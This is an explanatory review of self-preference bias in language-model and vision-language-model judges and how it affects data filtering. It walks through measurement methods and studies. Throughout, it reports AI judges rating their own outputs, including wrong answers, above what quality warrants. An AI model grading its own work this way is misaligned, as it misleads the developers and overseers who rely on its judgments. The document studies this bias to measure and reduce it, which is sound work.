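# Self-preference bias in language and vision-language model judges, and what it does to data filtering

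## What judge models, data filters and self-preference bias are

Self-preference bias is a language model's tendency to rate its own output higher than the output's quality warrants. Researchers first noticed it in benchmarks where one model grades the answers of several others. It also matters for training data, because developers now use models to select the web pages, image captions and written answers that the next model will be trained on.

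Suppose a team wants to train a small assistant on examples of good answers. It has two models, A and B, answer the same 10,000 questions. Nobody has time to read 20,000 answers, so the team asks A to score them all, including its own, and trains on the top-scored fifth. If A and B write equally well, with the quality of their answers spread along the same bell curve, a fair scorer would keep about 2,000 answers from each. But if A adds a bonus of 0.3 standard deviations (a made-up figure) to the scores of its own answers, the team keeps roughly 2,400 answers from A and 1,600 from B. The team could not detect this bias from the scores alone, because A would also score higher if its answers were better.

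Model A is both a *generator* and the *judge* here. A generator is the model or person that produced the text or image under review, and a judge is a model that scores an output or picks the better of two. The *filter* is the rule "keep the top-scored fifth".

*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open recipe for training chat models, describes a real pipeline of this kind. Four models, drawn at random from a pool, answer each prompt. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, then rates every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The developers average the four ratings, label the top answer "chosen" and one of the lower-rated answers "rejected", and train the new model to favour the chosen one. Their final mix for the smaller of two models had about 271,000 such pairs. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) estimates that GPT-4o's ratings cost around $10,000, and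 this low cost largely explains why people did not do the rating.

### How a judge arrives at a score

Most judges are ordinary chat models with a set of instructions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual set-ups. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it reads one answer and gives it a number. Either set-up can include a reference solution, which helps when the judge might get the question wrong. Pairwise comparisons pick up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, so anyone sorting millions of documents will mostly use single scores. Those scores, however, are likely to shift when the developer changes the judge model.

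A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and researchers can read these probabilities and compute a score from them instead of using the digit the judge prints. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) averaged the ratings 1 to 5, weighting each by its probability. If a judge assigns 60% to "4" and 40% to "5", its score is 4.4.

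The judge follows a rubric, the list of criteria in its prompt. One of the most widely copied rubrics comes from FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web pages chosen for their educational value. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reuses it, adding only information about the language. A page earns one point for containing some basic educational information, even amid advertisements, and another for covering educational topics, even if superficially or in a disorganised way. The third point requires material that is suitable for schools and introduces key concepts from the curriculum, and the fifth is for outstanding educational value. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), the paper behind the collection, reports that this additive scale worked better than the other formats FineWeb-Edu's developers tried. They also told the judge to focus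 on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

A rubric like this narrows the judge's discretion without removing it. "Outstanding" is a matter of taste, and whether a page is disorganised often is too. A preference for a particular style can influence these judgments.

### From scores to a filter

A basic filter scores every item and keeps those that meet a threshold. *FineInstructions* (2026) uses a small judge model of 3.8 billion parameters to rate question-and-answer pairs on a five-point scale, and keeps those rated 4 or higher. A filter can also use scores to decide how heavily to sample each item. For the web pages in its English training data, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes sampling weights of 4 for pages with an educational score of at least 2, 1 for pages between 1 and 2, and 0 for the rest. The zero weight removed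 8.9 trillion tokens, about half of that collection.

Running a large judge over trillions of tokens costs too much. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of FineWeb-Edu at the price of Gemini Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, would cost about $46 million. Developers therefore use the large model to score a sample, then train a small classifier to predict its scores.

For FineWeb-Edu, Llama-3-70B-Instruct (a chat model from Meta) scored 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5. The developers then took an embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers that roughly encodes its content, and trained a linear regression on top of it to predict Llama's scores, using 410,000 of them. They rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept every page with a 3 or higher. Filtering 15 trillion tokens this way took 6,000 hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips and left 1.3 trillion.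 Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *propella-1*, call this the dominant approach since 2024, and people still follow it closely. For *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a project on German web text, a newer Llama scored 500,000 pages and small regression models learned the scores.

The FineWeb developers tested the classifier on 50,000 of Llama's labels that they had held back. At the threshold of 3, it reached an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of pages kept by the classifier that Llama had scored at least 3 with the share of all such pages that the classifier kept. It therefore measures how closely the classifier reproduces Llama's labels, and it could be just as high if those labels were odd. The classifier can inherit any bias Llama has, to the extent that the embedding carries the cues that trigger it.

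### One pair of answers, four kinds of preference

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2025) gives a simple example in which a user asks for a list of blue items. GPT-4's answer first explains that as a language model it cannot see physical objects, then lists ten items and invites the user to be more specific. The answer from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, is "sure" followed by ten items. The human rater preferred the plain list, but each model preferred its own answer when acting as a judge.

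Both verdicts are cases of *self-preference*, meaning that a judge rates its own output above someone else's, deservedly or not. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdict matches the human one, so it is not a problem. GPT-4's verdict does not match. If GPT-4 departs from human raters in its own favour over many pairs, it shows *self-preference bias*, the part of self-preference that quality does not justify. A single pair cannot establish this bias, because Wataoka and his co-authors consider both answers good and another rater might have liked the disclaimer.

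*Same-family preference* is a judge's unjustified favour for models from the same developer, base model or line of training data. A different OpenAI model, which wrote neither answer, would show it if it compared GPT-4's list with one from another company's model and gave GPT-4 more credit than it had earned. The original pair cannot show this preference, since both answers come from OpenAI. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on this case alone, with judges that never see their own text.

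Finally, suppose a person writes a third answer, "jeans, blueberries, my car", and human raters like it best. If judges from several companies all rank it below both model-written lists, neither authorship nor model family can explain the result. The judges have a *shared preference for model-written text*. Panickssery and colleagues saw a similar pattern in news summaries. Their judges mostly scored the human-written summary lower than the model-written ones, but without human ratings we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the quality of the summaries.

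The team from the opening example could eliminate self-preference by having a third model, C, score the answers. If C comes from the same developer as A, though, same-family preference may remain. If the answers compete with human-written ones, shared preference may remain regardless of who made C.

None of these terms implies that a model has a self in any interesting sense, or even that it recognises its own writing. Panickssery and colleagues state that they use the word "self" empirically, to describe a model giving a high grade to text it wrote.

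### Why a high self-win rate proves nothing alone

The obvious test is to count how often a judge picks its own answer. The trouble is that good writers also win often.

In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) model the probability that a judge picks its own answer as σ(δ + b), where δ is the true difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival's, b is the bonus the judge gives to its own text, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A judge picks itself 73% of the time whether it has a quality lead of 1 and no bias or a bias of 1 and no quality lead, so that rate alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

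To separate them, one needs an outside estimate of δ. Researchers get this from a *gold judgment*, a quality label they take as the standard, which can come from people, from a program that checks whether answers are correct, or from a panel of other models. Chen and colleagues used a panel of three models. When Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct compared its own answers with those of a Llama model of similar size, it gave itself 52.3% of the wins, while the panel gave it 54.5%. A gap of two points on 500 questions could easily be chance, so this doesn't establish that Qwen underrated itself, but there is no sign that it overrated itself.

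*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) contains a similar case. Among ten judges that rated one another's selections, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between the scores it gave itself and those it gave others. Nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best.

A model that writes weak answers can also be badly biased without appearing so, for example if it awards itself 40% of the wins but deserves 25%. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, avoids this problem by holding the answer fixed and changing the judge. It compares how a model ranks its own answer with how outside judges rank the same answer. The quality of the answer cancels out, leaving a difference between judges, which is a much closer measure of self-preference bias.

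### Perplexity, CLIP score and position bias

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, with lower values meaning better prediction. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to each token before seeing it, so a perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, text from a judge's own family had a perplexity of about 2 for that judge and text from other families about 4, which is why familiarity is a leading candidate for the cause of the bias. Perplexity can also be used as a filter itself, but Idahl and colleagues point out that it accepts fluent nonsense and rejects unusual but valuable text.

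CLIP score measures how closely an image and a text match. CLIP uses one network for images and another for text to map both into the same vector space, where a photograph of a dog should be close to the words "a photograph of a dog". The score is the similarity of the two vectors. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes CLIP score as the predominant model-based filter for captioned images, limited to one image and one short caption at a time. CLIP writes no captions, so it has no output of its own to prefer. *Vision-language models*, which take images and text as input and can write text, have begun to replace CLIP as filters, and they do have output of their own that they could prefer.

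Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, usually the first. Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of deliberately similar answers in both orders, and it gave the same verdict both times in only 65% of cases. Claude-v1, an early model from Anthropic, did so in 24%. The common remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped, then either average the results or count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. Position bias does not affect a filter that scores one document at a time.

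### From first reports to controlled studies

The early evidence was only suggestive. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues observed that GPT-4 and Claude-v1 gave themselves more wins than human voters did. They called this "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology, but could not tell from their data whether the effect was real. A year later Panickssery and colleagues connected self-preference to a model's ability to recognize its own text, though they too had no human ratings of the summaries they used. Wataoka and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2024, compared judges with human votes and proposed perplexity as the underlying cause. By 2025 researchers were paying more attention to controlling for answer quality. Chen and colleagues subtracted a panel's verdict from the judge's, and other groups moved to mathematics and code, where a program can check which answers are right.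 *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, a 2026 paper by Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, pointed out that a judge that got a question wrong may be unable to tell good answers from bad ones, and so pick its own wrong answer fairly often by chance. When they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer, much of the supposed self-preference remained. Some of the bias did hold up under their test, and Awuni and colleagues found same-family preference in all four model families they examined, after correcting for the strength of each family's answers.

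## Testing whether a language model judge overrates its own text

Every test of self-preference bias measures how a judge treats its own answers, then subtracts an estimate of their quality. The choice of estimate can determine the result. Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small Alibaba model, appeared heavily biased in one team's test and unbiased in another's, even though the second team reused the first team's answers.

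### Subtracting a gold judgment

The first team was Chen, Wang and colleagues. Their measure, the DBG score, is the gap between a judge that adds a bonus b to its own answer's quality lead δ and a gold judge that adds none:

DBG = average over all questions of [σ(δ + b) − σ(δ)]

The DBG score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the gold win rate, which the team took from the combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. When Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, it gave itself a win rate of 62.8%. The three-model panel gave it 60.2%, so its DBG score was 2.6 points.

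Larger models had much lower scores. Against the same Llama, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Llama-3.1 models without chat training scored 21.6 points at 8 billion parameters and 0.4 at 70 billion. The team therefore recommends using larger models as judges.

Reasoning ability made no clear difference. The team tested two models that write out long chains of reasoning, both built on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base. One, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, scored 4.8 points, and the other, QwQ-32B, scored 0.6. Each score comes from 500 questions. If the judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of them, the standard error is about 2.2 points, so the gap between 2.6 and 4.8 could easily be noise.

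A DBG score also depends on how evenly the two writers are matched, because σ flattens out at both ends. A bonus of b = 1 adds 23 points to the win rate when the answers are equally good, but only 3 points when the judge's answers already lead by δ = 3. For example, the panel gave QwQ 92.4% of the wins, so it had only 7.6 points left to gain. If the quality gap were the same on every question, QwQ's DBG score of 0.6 points would correspond to a bonus of 0.09, and the ordinary Qwen model's 2.6 points to a nearly equal bonus of 0.11.

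The DBG score has a bigger problem with weak models. A judge that guesses will pick its own answer about half the time. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of the time, its DBG score will be 42 points even if it has no preference for its own text. Qwen2.5-0.5B's score of 41.7 is about what one would expect from a model that both writes and judges poorly.

Averaging the judgments of the panel's three models cancels their biases only if the biases point in different directions. Any preference that all three share stays in the gold judgment. The team compared the panel with human annotators on 100 questions. The overall win rates for the stronger of two models were close, at 66% and 63%, but the panel and the annotators agreed on only 74 of the questions. Most of the disagreements cancelled out in the win rates, but they might not for a judge whose answers have a quality that the panel likes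 and people don't.

### Tasks where a program can check the answer

In mathematics, factual quizzes and code, a program can check answers in place of the panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had 11 judges compare their own answers with those of the same seven rivals on competition mathematics (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on general knowledge (MMLU) and short programming problems (MBPP+). To test whether a preference was deserved, the team looked only at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

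They then separated justified self-preference, which they call "legitimate", from the harmful kind:

justified share = own picks where the judge's answer was right ÷ all own picks

harmful rate = own picks where the judge's answer was wrong ÷ all disputes where it was wrong

On MATH500, the justified share was 96.6% for Qwen2.5-72B and about 95% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama. On the other two tasks, the share for these models was between 81% and 89%. The team concludes that strong models favour their own answers mostly because those answers are better.

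The percentages support that conclusion less strongly than they appear to. If a model is right in 90 of 100 disputes and, as a judge, always picks its own answer without reading anything, its justified share is 90%. A high share can therefore come from answering correctly, with no skill in judging. The same problem affects the team's finding that better problem-solvers are better judges, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90. A judge that always picked its own answer would be right exactly as often as its answers were, so better problem-solvers would score higher as judges too.

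The harmful rate doesn't have this defect, since it covers only cases where the judge's own answer is wrong and the other answer is correct. On MATH500 and MMLU, this rate tended to rise with the judge's ability. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answer in 86% of such cases on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. If a strong model were used to filter its own mathematics solutions, few of them would be wrong, but the filter would let most of the wrong ones through.

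Even so, a high harmful rate may only reflect poor judging on problems that the judge itself couldn't solve.

*Can LLMs Reason Like Automated Theorem Provers for Rust Verification?* (2026) presents a benchmark of proofs about Rust programs and reports how often each candidate judge accepted an incorrect proof on 100 hand-labelled tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate was 9.6 percentage points higher for incorrect proofs from its own model family than for those from other families, and Gemini 3 Flash's was 7.7 points higher. GPT-5.2 accepted no incorrect proofs. Accepting incorrect proofs is the error a filter operator most wants to avoid, but the comparison assumes that mistakes in the two groups of proofs are equally easy to detect. If Claude's failed proofs contain subtler mistakes than other models' failed proofs, even an impartial judge would accept more of them.

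Researchers have also used a checker to test how models treat corrections to their own writing. A model wrote a draft that broke a formatting or content rule, and the checker confirmed both the violation and that a proposed edit fixed it. Then either the model that wrote the draft or a fresh model that hadn't written it accepted or rejected the edit. Across four model families and 85 comparisons, models that wrote the draft rejected good edits about as often as fresh models did, with a gap of −5.1 percentage points (95% interval −12.9 to +2.7). The sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 points, and several of the biases in this literature are smaller than that. Accepting a correction is a different task from choosing between two finished answers, so this null result doesn't contradict the harmful rates on MATH500.

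### Comparing a judge's own mistakes with other models' mistakes

To find out whether a judge would have fallen for anyone's wrong answer, Roytburg and colleagues tried other models' wrong answers on it. Suppose judge J gets a geometry problem wrong and a reference model R gets it right. J first compares its own answer with R's. It then compares R's answer with one from another model, K, which also lost to R. The measure is

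excess = average of [P(J picks its own losing answer over R's) − P(J picks K's losing answer over R's)]

If J picks both losing answers 60% of the time, the excess is zero and J is simply bad at judging geometry.

The team applied this control to four earlier experimental set-ups, covering 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. About half of the reported biases remained statistically significant. The team estimated that, on average, 89.6% of the measured bias also appeared when the judge assessed another model's losing answer, leaving 10.4% specific to the judge's own answers.

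The team used the published answers and gold labels from the DBG experiment, one of the four set-ups. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on open-ended requests. The third column is the difference between the other two.

| Qwen2.5 judge | Picks own losing answer | Picks another model's losing answer | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
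| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | +4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest judge performed at chance, regardless of who had written the answer. The largest was far more accurate, but it accepted its own losing answers about twice as often as other models' losing answers. This is compatible with the earlier, opposite result about size, because the DBG score counts all unearned wins, while the excess covers only the cases the judge should lose, and a large model has fewer of those. The 32B model is still the better choice of these two judges because it accepts fewer bad answers, both its own and other models', although its remaining errors favor its own answers and the small model's do not.

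The control also changes one of the best-known early results. In the news-summary experiment of Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 picked its own losing summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles with an average probability of 49%. When Roytburg's team substituted other models' losing summaries, the figure was 67%, so GPT-4 favored its own weak summaries less than those of other models. This evidence is thin because it covers 59 summaries and GPT-5 supplied the gold labels. Self-preference persisted on MMLU, where Llama-3.3-70B picked its own wrong answers with a probability of 65%, against 42% for other models' wrong answers. The gap for Qwen2.5-72B was 19 points.

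K's answer might differ in quality from J's, because it only has to lose to the same reference. One could be slightly worse than the reference and the other much worse. To check this, the team compared overall win rates and found that the judges' rates correlated at 0.85 with those of their substitutes. They also repeated the test using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and again using only models of similar accuracy. The findings held, with wider margins of error.

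A harder problem is that substitutes may come from the judge's own family. If a Qwen judge overrates all Qwen text and K is another Qwen model, the subtraction removes some of the same-family preference along with the bad judging. The excess is best understood as the judge's preference for its own text beyond any other preferences it has. Someone running a filter also has to consider those other preferences and the bad judging, because a judge that accepts half of all wrong answers is useless as a filter even if its excess is zero.

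Some of the strongest results also rest on very few cases. Qwen2.5-72B's excess of 20 points on MATH500 comes from 20 problems. Before the subtraction, the team measured a 54% probability that this model would vote for its own wrong answer, whereas Chen, Wei and colleagues had reported 86%. The newer figure averages the probabilities behind the votes and the older one counts verdicts, so they needn't match, but a gap this large is a reason to treat both as approximate.

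### Pairs of equal quality

Another approach is to use pairs of equally good answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), Yang, Hu and colleagues had 20 models answer 100 open-ended questions. Two other models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored all 2,000 answers from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers treated two answers to the same question as equal in quality if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended cleaning a showerhead by tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers averaged 9.25 and 9.375.

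Each judge then saw every pair twice, with the order swapped. The test uses three quantities:

- PIR, the "probabilistic inclination ratio", is the share of equal-quality pairs in which the judge picks its own answer in both orders.
- Null-PIR is the corresponding share for pairs written by two other models. One answer in each pair is the designated target, and the pair counts if the judge picks the target in both orders.
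- β = PIR − Null-PIR is the estimated self-preference bias.

Eight judges had a positive β, nine had a negative β, and three had a β close to zero. The table shows six of these judges. The last column gives each judge's accuracy on 100 easy pairs, in which the two scores differed by at least 2.5 points.

| Judge | PIR | Null-PIR | β | Accuracy on easy pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 0.741 | 0.434 | +0.307 | 87% |
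| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.566 | 0.341 | +0.226 | 82% |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.395 | 0.371 | +0.024 | 82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.007 | 0.007 | −0.001 | 51% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.007 | 0.108 | −0.102 | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.193 | 0.422 | −0.229 | 84% |

At face value, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat strongly favours itself and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favours its rivals. The two DeepSeek models differ by 0.2 although one is the other's successor, so a developer who updates a judge can't assume that an old measurement still applies. Yang and colleagues also found no clear correlation between β and the quality of a model's own answers.

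Scoring the answers cost $77.81, compared with an estimated $5,000 to $7,500 for human annotators. How much one can conclude from β depends on the two scoring models, how the test handles position bias, and what Null-PIR actually subtracts.

To validate the scores, three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of indistinguishable quality, with an emphasis on close calls. The automatic method agreed with the experts on whether two answers were equal in 79.8% of cases. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.64 by Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance, and this is respectable for such fine distinctions. The 79.8% is not corrected for chance, so how good it is depends on how many of the pairs were equal to begin with.

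The margin of 0.25 is also smaller than the noise in the scores, since GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer. This matters most for judges that write well. When a usually excellent writer and a usually mediocre one receive the same noisy score, the score probably underrates the excellent writer's answer slightly and overrates the other. The excellent writer's answer is therefore likely to be better, and a fair judge would pick it more than half the time. This could explain part of LongCat's positive β, since its answers scored well on average. However, Claude's answers also scored well, and its β is the most negative of all.

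Position bias is a more serious problem, because only choices that stay the same when the answers swap places count. Llama-3.2-3B almost always picked an answer by its place in the prompt, so its PIR, Null-PIR and β are all near zero. These values don't show whether it favors its own text. Yang and colleagues anticipated such cases and excluded any judge with less than 80% accuracy on the easy pairs, which removed seven of the 20, including Llama-3.2-3B.

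Their accuracy threshold doesn't solve the whole problem, because Null-PIR depends only on how often the judge makes a stable choice, regardless of which answers it picks. Null-PIR includes every pair of outside answers twice, with each answer serving once as the target. If the judge makes a stable choice between them, exactly one of the two entries counts; otherwise, neither does. Null-PIR is therefore always half the share of pairs on which the judge is stable. Claude's 0.422 means it made a stable choice on about 84% of outside pairs. Kimi-K2-Thinking's 0.108 means about 22%, which is less than the 50% expected from coin tosses, so position must have decided most of its verdicts.

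As a result, β reflects both which answers the judge prefers and whether it is as decisive about its own answers as about other models'. Claude picked its own answer in both orders in 19% of pairs. If its choices were stable on 84% of those pairs too, it chose the rival's answer about three times as often as its own, which would be a real bias against its own text. But if they were stable on only 39%, it split its stable choices evenly and had no preference. Telling these cases apart would require the number of stable losses.

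Such differences in decisiveness do occur. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which models chose between human and model-written product descriptions. When Llama 3.1 70B judged descriptions it had written, position decided 72% of the cases, compared with 26% for descriptions by other models. The raw counts suggested a bias of about 20 percentage points against its own text, but among the choices that stayed the same in both orders, the difference was 2 points in its favour. Across the four sets of comparisons that Żatuchin could examine, position decided the choice about equally often for a judge's own text and for other text. The problem may therefore average out over many judges, but it can badly distort the result for a single one.

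A high PIR is easier to trust than a negative result, because position bias cannot make a judge choose its own answer in both orders. LongCat did so in 74% of pairs.

Still, judges in general may prefer LongCat's answers for qualities that GPT-5 and Gemini's scores don't capture. Yang and colleagues intended Null-PIR to remove the effect of general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. It can't, because it averages over arbitrary targets and so equals half the stable share whatever the judge prefers. The right control would be how often other judges pick LongCat's answers in the same pairs, which requires results for every combination of judge and generator.

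The paper's results by task type are too unreliable to use. A Qwen3 reasoning model's β on text generation is 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in another, while its overall β is 0.124.

### Many judges on the same answers

With several judges scoring the same set of answers, a regression can estimate quality and bias together. In its simplest form, the model is

score = quality of the generator + leniency of the judge + bonus if the judge is also the generator

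*CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, uses a version of this method for yes-or-no verdicts. It predicts whether a judge will call a response unacceptable, and applies the bonus to any response from the judge's own family. Judges were modestly more lenient towards their own family, after allowing for how strict each judge was and how often each model's responses failed. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) used labels from third-party judges to control for quality. Roytburg and colleagues object that this approach doesn't distinguish deserved from undeserved self-preference, so the practical harm of self-preference remains unclear.

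Unreliable judges can distort a regression estimate of self-preference. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* at first found a significantly positive self-preference coefficient for the average score. But two of the judges gave inflated ratings and barely distinguished good work from bad. After excluding them, the researchers found no significant self-preference on any criterion.

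The same analysis found large differences between judges. The 20 values of β from Yang and colleagues range from −0.229 to +0.307, but their mean is +0.017, which taken alone would suggest that self-preference bias hardly exists. A developer who uses a particular judge therefore needs the value for that judge.

Human ratings can serve as a baseline for measuring self-preference. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes a test on answers by three models to the same questions in several languages. For each answer, the researchers calculated how far a judge's score was above or below that judge's average for the three answers. They then subtracted the human rater's deviation and the mean deviation among judges from other model families. The remainder was at most 0.035 standard deviations in either direction for each of the three families, which chance could easily explain. The design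 is careful, but the test was a side check in a study on another subject and covered few families.

The most recent models have fared worse. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, dated September 2026, covers two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. All eight answered 620 questions that practising physicians had asked, and each then ranked the eight answers from best to worst without knowing who had written them. The main measure is

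rank bias = average rank from the seven outside judges − rank from the answer's own judge

All eight judges, even those whose answers ranked among the weakest, favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26). In simulated consultations with patients the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, with no clear change as the conversations grew longer. Telling the judges who had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by 0.094 places.

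Self-preference in the outside judges can inflate these figures, because ranks are relative and a judge that moves its own answer up pushes the others down. If every judge lifts its own answer by the same amount, a measured bias of 1.22 places corresponds to a lift of about 1.07. More importantly, there is no gold judgment to check the rankings against. A model trained to value thoroughness will tend to write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly. If the outside judges give more weight to brevity, the measure records the difference as bias, and only physicians could settle which side judges quality better.

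The results for Anthropic's models show how much depends on the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the most negative β of the 20 judges on open-ended questions, but it overrated Rust proofs written by its own model family. Its successors Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 both favoured their own medical answers. The tasks and measures differ too much to show whether the models changed. Looking impartial in a test on one kind of text is therefore not a good reason to choose a judge for filtering another kind.

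Language model judges can favour their own text even when they use a detailed rubric. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested judges that use yes-or-no criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. According to the summary in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, they found that self-preference persists even when the criteria are fully objective. The medical study gives some support to this finding, because its judges favoured their own answers both with and without criteria. They normally scored accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness before ranking the answers, but for a subset of 100 questions they ranked the answers with no criteria. FineWeb-Edu's additive scale for web pages also splits quality into separate criteria, and these results give no reason to expect that such a scale would remove the bias by itself.

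## Whose text a judge favours, and why

A judge that favours its own text may prefer only that text, text from sibling models as well, or model-written text in general. To tell these apart, researchers have several models write texts and then have each model judge all of them.

### The generator-by-judge matrix

Suppose models A, B and C each write descriptions of the same products. Each model then acts as a judge and chooses between a model's description and a human one. The table gives invented figures for how often each judge chose the model's description.

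| Description by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Judge A chose its own descriptions 80% of the time and the other two models' descriptions 57.5% of the time on average. This 22.5-point gap overstates A's self-preference, because judges B and C chose A's descriptions almost as often as A did. Judge C showed some self-preference even though it chose its own descriptions less often (62%) than the others' (70%), because A and B each chose C's descriptions even less often.

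Żatuchin uses a model that accounts for this:

y_ij = μ + a_i + b_j + γ[i = j] + e_ij

Here y_ij is the share of choices in which judge j picked generator i's text over the human text, and μ is the overall level. The term a_i is the extra appeal of generator i's text to every judge, and b_j is judge j's extra preference for model-written text in general. The bracket [i = j] equals 1 when the judge wrote the text and 0 otherwise, so γ is the additional preference that judges show for their own text. The residual is e_ij.

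If every model judges every model's text, the best-fitting γ is simply the mean of the diagonal minus the mean of the other cells:

γ = (0.80 + 0.66 + 0.62)/3 − (0.78 + 0.79 + 0.60 + 0.61 + 0.55 + 0.54)/6 = 0.693 − 0.645 = 0.048

The own-model premium, γ, is therefore under 5 points. This is an average over the three models. After removing the appeal of each model's text and the model's general tendency to favour model text, the premium is 3.2 points for A and 5.7 for both B and C. A looked like the most biased judge but is the least biased of the three.

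Estimating same-family preference requires another term in the statistical model, for cells where the judge and the generator are different models from one family. Estimating a shared preference for model-written text requires data from outside the matrix, because all three judges might like the model descriptions for good reasons. The judges in the example chose these descriptions 66% of the time overall. If people had chosen them 45% of the time, the 21-point difference would be an estimate of the shared preference.

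Żatuchin tests whether chance could produce a given γ by shuffling the names of the judges. If authorship makes no difference, it shouldn't matter which judge is labelled the author of which text. The p-value is therefore the share of all possible relabellings that give a γ at least as large as the real one. Three models allow only six relabellings, so p can't fall below 0.17 however strong the pattern is, whereas five models allow 120.

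### Models like model-written text more than people do

In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected data of this kind with five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. The human texts were 109 product descriptions from a shopping website, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film summaries from Wikipedia.

The models wrote their versions without seeing the human ones. For products, GPT-4 first reduced the seller's description to a list of features, and each model then wrote a new description from the list. For papers, the models read the full text without the abstract. Laurito and colleagues had to specify a length because the models otherwise wrote abstracts two to three times as long as the originals. For films, the models received only the title and the year.

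The judges recommended a product to buy, a paper to include in a literature review or a film to purchase, rather than grading the writing. They saw each pair of texts in both orders. People faced the same choices for the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written them. The table shows how often the model's version was chosen.

| Texts | GPT-4's version, model judges | GPT-4's version, people | GPT-3.5's version, model judges | GPT-3.5's version, people |
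|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% | 66% | 29% |
| Abstracts | 78% | 61% | 60% | 49% |
| Films | 70% | 58% | 56% | 57% |

Żatuchin reports that all five models favoured GPT-4's product descriptions, choosing them between 77% and 95% of the time.

Laurito and colleagues count as bias only the amount by which models prefer LLM-written text more often than people do. People also preferred GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries to the originals, so the models' preference for them may be partly deserved. The excess for GPT-4's text is 53 percentage points on products, 17 on abstracts and 12 on films, while there is none for GPT-3.5's film summaries.

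The human baseline comes from only 13 research assistants, with six for each kind of text. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) agree that larger and more varied groups should repeat the comparison. They also point out that the human texts were not amateur work, since online sellers often hire professionals and researchers put a lot of effort into abstracts. Six people could easily have an unusual taste in films, and that could explain the 12-point gap there more easily than an unusual taste in products could explain the 53-point gap.

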